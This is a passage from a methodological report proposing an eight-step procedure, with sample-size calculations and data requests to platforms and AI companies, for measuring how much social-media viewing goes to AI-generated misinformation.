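The closest thing to a plan for such a measurement comes from EDMO, the European fact-checking network. Its proposal, *Structural Indicators of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Nenadić, Brogi and colleagues, 2024), sets out eight indicators that the EU could track over time. It would measure prevalence with a random sample of public content weighted by views, with about 10,000 views for each country and language, and study the audience through surveys and panels of citizens. None of the eight indicators was about AI, but Science Feedback, which built its study on this framework, added an AI indicator in its second wave. An eight-step procedure could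 extend the framework to estimate AI's own contribution.

### The procedure

1. Write down the quantity, the total and the definitions before collecting anything. A good statement would be "the share of all TikTok views in Spain in March 2027 that went to AI-generated misinformation", with a rule for hard cases such as AI translations. Researchers who choose the total afterwards can get anything from 19% to 64% out of one set of TikTok labels. A loosely defined quantity is also easy to misread. In 2023 a company called TrustLab ran a pilot of the EU's indicators and, according to Science Feedback, ended up measuring how much disinformation appeared in searches for disinformation-related keywords. That shows how easy disinformation is to find, but it's a poor guide to how much people see when they aren't looking for it.

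2. Draw a random sample of views from the platform's own logs. Facebook (2019) uses this method for content that breaks its rules, and compares it to testing a sample of air for pollutants. The sample doesn't depend on what fact-checkers noticed or which keywords somebody picked, so it avoids the selection bias in counts of flagged posts. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that does this every day at Pinterest, the image-sharing site where they work. They found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports from users. The platform should save a copy of each sampled post on the same day, in case moderators later delete it.

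3. Have fact-checkers judge whether each post is misinformation before anyone tells them whether AI made it. Two should label every post separately, with a third to settle disagreements. A fact-checker who already knows that a video is synthetic may be quicker to call it false, which would inflate AI's share. Science Feedback's fact-checkers worked in this order, but they could see an obvious avatar for themselves. A stricter test would give some fact-checkers only a written version of the claim, such as "honey raises testosterone". This doesn't work for a video of an invented event, where the picture is the claim, but fact-checkers can still find out whether the event happened. They should also mark posts that mislead only because they are synthetic, such as a fake rescue of a baby, so that readers can leave these out.

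4. Use several methods to establish which posts AI made, and measure how often each method is wrong. The methods could include hidden watermarks, AI companies' records, automatic detectors and inspection by eye. One method is rarely enough. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, went back over the 112 AI-related items from Full Fact's caseload and found that the fact-checkers had been unequivocal about AI's involvement in only 33. In 13 more they had written "almost certainly" or something close to it, and in the other 66 they had been less sure or hadn't assessed the likelihood. Researchers should check the accurate posts for AI as well. If AI made 24% of the misinformation on TikTok and also 24% of the accurate videos, then people who spread misinformation are using AI no more than everyone else. Simon and Altay include the volume of AI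 content relative to human content among the open questions in their research agenda.

5. Correct the results for the errors measured in the previous step, using the Rogan–Gladen formula. Even a 0.5% rate of false alarms would make a true share of 1% look like 1.5%.

6. Repeat the measurement every month, and compare total misinformation before and after people's access to AI suddenly changes. The release of a new video generator is a good occasion, but outsiders seldom know the date in advance. Two waves six months apart, like Science Feedback's, would mix the generator's effect with everything else that happened in those six months.

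7. Estimate the effect of a view by experiment. Researchers should pick the test items at random from the view-weighted sample, because the most striking fakes would give too high an average. They should show some participants the AI version of a claim, others a version that a person made, and a third group neither. Asking everyone again a few weeks later would show whether the effect lasted.

8. Publish the labels, the code and intervals that cover every known source of error. Amarasinghe and colleagues published their code and labelled posts, but platform restrictions prevented them from sharing which keyword had found which post. Other researchers can therefore check most of their work but can't rerun the part about keywords, which was the largest source of uncertainty.

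Researchers who have two good methods for the fourth step can also estimate how many AI-made posts both methods missed. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If $n_1$ is the number of posts that the first method identifies, $n_2$ the number that the second identifies, and $n_{12}$ the number on both lists, the estimated total is

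$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{n_{12}}$$

Suppose AI companies' records show that 60 false posts were AI-made, inspectors identify 50 as AI-made, and 40 posts are on both lists. The inspectors caught 40 of the 60 posts in the records, or two thirds. If they also caught two thirds of all AI-made false posts, there are 75 in total. The two lists together contain 70, so both methods missed about five. The estimate will be too low if both methods tend to catch the same crude fakes, which seems likely.

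### How many posts

Facebook is a realistic case for working out sample sizes, because AI-generated misinformation got about 1% of its views on Science Feedback's five topics. To estimate a share $p$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, researchers need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

posts. For a share of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.000004, or about 9,500 view-weighted posts. The 10,000 views that Nenadić and colleagues proposed for each country and language would be just enough.

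Comparing two waves takes a different formula. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that if the change is real they'll detect it four times out of five. If the share goes from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each wave needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

posts. Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.5% takes about 7,700 posts per wave.

Science Feedback labelled about 2,000 relevant posts per platform and leaves some of them out of its formula for misinformation. With 2,000 posts, an estimate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.44 percentage points either way, and comparing two waves of that size would reliably detect only a rise to about 2.1% or more. AI-generated misinformation on Facebook could therefore grow by half between waves, and the study would probably not find a significant change.

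The table shows how many posts a study would need to sample to estimate each platform's share to within a fifth of its value, for example 1% give or take 0.2 points. As before, the shares come from multiplying Science Feedback's published figures.

| Platform | AI-made misinformation, share of topical views | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 6.0% | 1,500 |
| YouTube | 2.3% | 4,100 |
| Facebook | 1.0% | 9,500 |
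| X | 0.5% | 19,100 |
| Instagram | 0.2% | 47,900 |

Measuring AI-made misinformation as a share of all views is harder still. If the five topics accounted for 5% of Facebook's views, AI-made misinformation on those topics would make up 0.05% of all views there, and researchers would need about 190,000 posts to measure it.

All these numbers are minimums, because they assume a random sample and perfect labels. Amarasinghe and colleagues' interval for TikTok was about 2.6 times as wide when it included keyword and fact-checker uncertainty as when it included only sampling error. Shrinking a random sample by a factor of about 6.6 would widen the interval by the same amount, so their roughly 1,100 posts gave about as much precision as 170 randomly drawn and perfectly labelled ones. If the same factor applied to Facebook, the 9,500 posts would become about 63,000. Labelling more posts wouldn't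 reduce the keyword error, but a random sample from the platform's logs would remove it.

Labelling errors would remain, and they are hard to measure accurately enough when the share is only 1%. Suppose fact-checkers wrongly classify 0.5% of other posts as AI-generated misinformation, and researchers estimate this error rate from 2,000 posts known to be harmless. The estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which is more than the 0.2 points allowed for the whole measurement. Checking every positive a second time would take less work. A sample of 9,500 posts would produce about 95 real cases and 47 false alarms, so a team of experts could examine all 142 in detail. Researchers could estimate how many cases the fact-checkers miss by mixing known fakes into the posts awaiting review.

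Platforms can also cut the number of posts people need to label by sampling risky ones more heavily. They would use an automatic risk score to set each post's chance of being picked, then give posts with a higher chance less weight in the total. Suppose the score singles out 10% of views that contain 80% of the AI-generated misinformation. Labelling about 1,800 posts from that group and 2,800 from the rest would give the same margin of error as labelling 9,500 drawn at random. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label this way. The score affects only which posts people look at, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

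### How existing approaches score

The table scores five approaches against the eight steps, as people have usually carried them out so far. The scores are judgement calls.

| Requirement | Flagged-item counts | Science Feedback | Tracking panels | Detector extensions | Chatbot audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity and total stated in advance | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Random sample of views | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
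| Falsity judged first and independently | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| AI origin established, with known error rates | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Errors corrected | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Compared with a counterfactual | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Effects tested by experiment | No | No | No | No | No |
| Data and intervals published | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

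Science Feedback does best on prevalence. It gets a "no" for AI origin because nobody measured how often its fact-checkers misjudged whether content was AI-generated. Panels show which people see which content, but they identify misinformation using lists of dubious sources and usually ignore AI. Detector extensions look for AI-generated content but don't check whether it is true.

Chatbot audits easily establish AI origin, because the answers are known to come from a chatbot. They are rated "partly" on the counterfactual because NPR compared chatbots with ordinary search results. Their weakness is the choice of questions. Bode and Groome report that in an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, answers about voter eligibility and how, when and where to vote were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. They also report that Jonathan Nagler of New York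 University found that 5% to 18% of the queries in two collections of real Grok and ChatGPT conversations were political. If all those political questions were as easy as Greene's, people would get between about 3 and 14 wrong political answers per 1,000 queries. This is only a rough guide, because real political questions aren't all as easy, and the conversations come from different people and older models than the audit. An audit could do better by using a random sample of real questions.

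### What researchers could do now

Researchers could run a smaller version without the platforms' help. Science Feedback drew 14,400 posts for its second wave, spread evenly across six platforms and four countries. To estimate the AI share on TikTok, YouTube and Facebook to within a fifth for each platform across all four countries, researchers would need about 15,100 posts in total. The same team could therefore get much better estimates for those three platforms by dropping the other three for one wave, although it would have to draw some extra posts to replace irrelevant ones.

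Researchers would still have to use keywords to find posts, but they could learn more about the error this causes. Two teams could write their keyword lists separately and compare results to see how much the findings depend on who picked the words. LinkedIn supplied a random sample, so researchers could also label a few thousand of those posts, apply the keywords afterwards, and see what share of the misinformation the keywords would have found. The answer might not hold for TikTok, and misinformation is so rare on LinkedIn that they would need a large sample, but nobody seems to have tried this check.

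To measure how accurately fact-checkers and detectors identify AI-generated videos, researchers could make their own test set. They would create videos with the newest generators, add real videos of the same kind, then upload them all to private accounts and download them again so that the files go through the platform's usual compression. Fact-checkers and detectors would label these videos mixed in with the study's sample, without knowing which were which. This would give error rates for the current month on videos like those in the study. For text, researchers would have to rely on statistical estimates for the whole collection or leave text out.

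A panel of volunteers who donate their viewing histories could show roughly what share of viewing goes to the chosen topics and whether a small group accounts for most of the exposure. Monthly collection and a modest experiment are also possible now, if someone funds them.

This version could support a statement such as "AI-generated misinformation got between 4% and 9% of views on the TikTok posts our keywords found on these topics". It would still miss posts that don't match the keywords, posts from smaller accounts on Facebook and Instagram, and posts that moderators removed before collection. It couldn't show why the platform recommended a video. AI-generated misinformation's share of all viewing would remain a rough guess, because people who agree to donate their viewing histories may have unusual habits.

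### What the companies would have to supply

A full measurement would require each platform to provide a random sample of views and the total number of views in the same country and period. For each sampled post, the platform would also need to provide the date, a saved copy, any AI label or internal detector result, and whether the viewer followed the account or was recommended the post.

Platforms can draw such samples. YouTube samples views and sends the videos to reviewers to estimate the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Google paid the statistician Arnold Barnett to examine the method, and he called it "thoroughly sensible", according to Analysis Group's *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021). But the published figures measure violations of each company's own rules, either overall or in categories such as hate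 speech. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) identified only three platforms that published such figures (Facebook, YouTube and Snap), and noted that Facebook's exact methods were unclear. Pinterest keeps its absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential.

Nenadić and colleagues also asked each platform for the 500 or so biggest pieces of disinformation in each country, with the number of views each received before and after the platform acted. That list would be useful for studying enforcement, but it couldn't replace the random sample, because each platform would use its own definition of disinformation and could include only what it had found.

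Payment records would help with the counterfactual. Science Feedback asked all six platforms for them in January 2026 through the EU's new data access system but had received no response when it published its report.

AI companies would have to supply two things. The first is a way to look up what their systems have generated. A company would store a digital fingerprint of everything its system produces, and researchers would submit the false posts in their sample and get a yes or no for each. Fingerprints that still match after cropping and compression would work better than ones that require an exact copy. A match would be much stronger evidence than an AI detector's result, and researchers would never see anyone's prompts. Storing fingerprints for billions of outputs would cost money, and short texts are probably too similar to one another for this to work.

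Researchers would also need access to tools that read watermarks and other marks of origin. Google's invisible watermark, SynthID, already helps expert users identify AI video, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues note that Google has announced partnerships with Nvidia and OpenAI to extend watermarks across more tools and platforms. A single tool that reads every company's marks would save researchers from running each post through half a dozen. Because people can run some models on their own computers, a post's origin would remain unknown even if no company identified it as its own model's output, and researchers should report such posts separately.

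For chatbots, they would also have to supply a random sample of real conversations.

### Cost, privacy and other objections

Fact-checking thousands of posts is slow. If two people each spend five minutes on every post, 9,500 posts take almost 1,600 hours of work, or about 40 working weeks for one person. That is feasible for one platform in one country. Covering six platforms in all 27 EU countries would mean checking about 1.5 million posts, which would take one person about 150 years and is too much to do by hand.

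AI labelling could make such a measurement feasible. Dobi and colleagues estimate that labels from a language model cost about 95% less than human ones. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas, enough to detect weekly changes in prevalence as small as 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. On a test set, the model's combined score for catching violations and avoiding false alarms came within about 0.5% of human reviewers'. But deciding whether a post breaks Pinterest's rules is probably easier than deciding whether a claim about yesterday's fighting is true. A sensible compromise would be to let the model clear the obviously harmless posts and have people judge the rest, along with a random selection of the cleared ones.

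Estimating the share of views that go to AI-generated misinformation requires only public posts and their view counts, not the identities of viewers. Measuring how unevenly exposure is spread requires records of individuals, so privacy is a bigger problem there. Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users first and then sampling each user's views, though they haven't yet done this. Keeping such records on a secure system limits how much others can check. *Social-HUMINT* (2026), which presents a method for measuring what individual people see on social media, withholds its raw data for privacy reasons and offers only aggregated data on request.

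Some people will object to anybody deciding what is false, and they have a point when a government or a platform does it. Researchers can make their judgements easier to challenge by recruiting fact-checkers with different political views and publishing every label with its reasons. They can also report a range. If all the fact-checkers call 15 of 100 posts false, and at least one calls 35 false, the estimate is 15% to 35%, depending on how many fact-checkers must agree. Anyone who disagrees with the definition could recalculate the result with another. Independence from funders matters too, and Nenadić and colleagues argue that the only workable arrangement is a properly financed research project that runs for several years. Measuring prevalence also doesn't require anyone to remove a post.

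The hardest objection is that detectors fall behind the generators. Researchers could tell when this happens by using fresh test sets, because the intervals around their estimates would widen as detectors got worse. If they saved copies of their samples, they could later recheck them with better detectors or against company records and revise their estimates. If detection failed completely, they could no longer estimate the AI-generated share, but they could still measure total misinformation before and after a new generator came out, because fact-checkers can judge whether a claim is false without knowing how the video was made.
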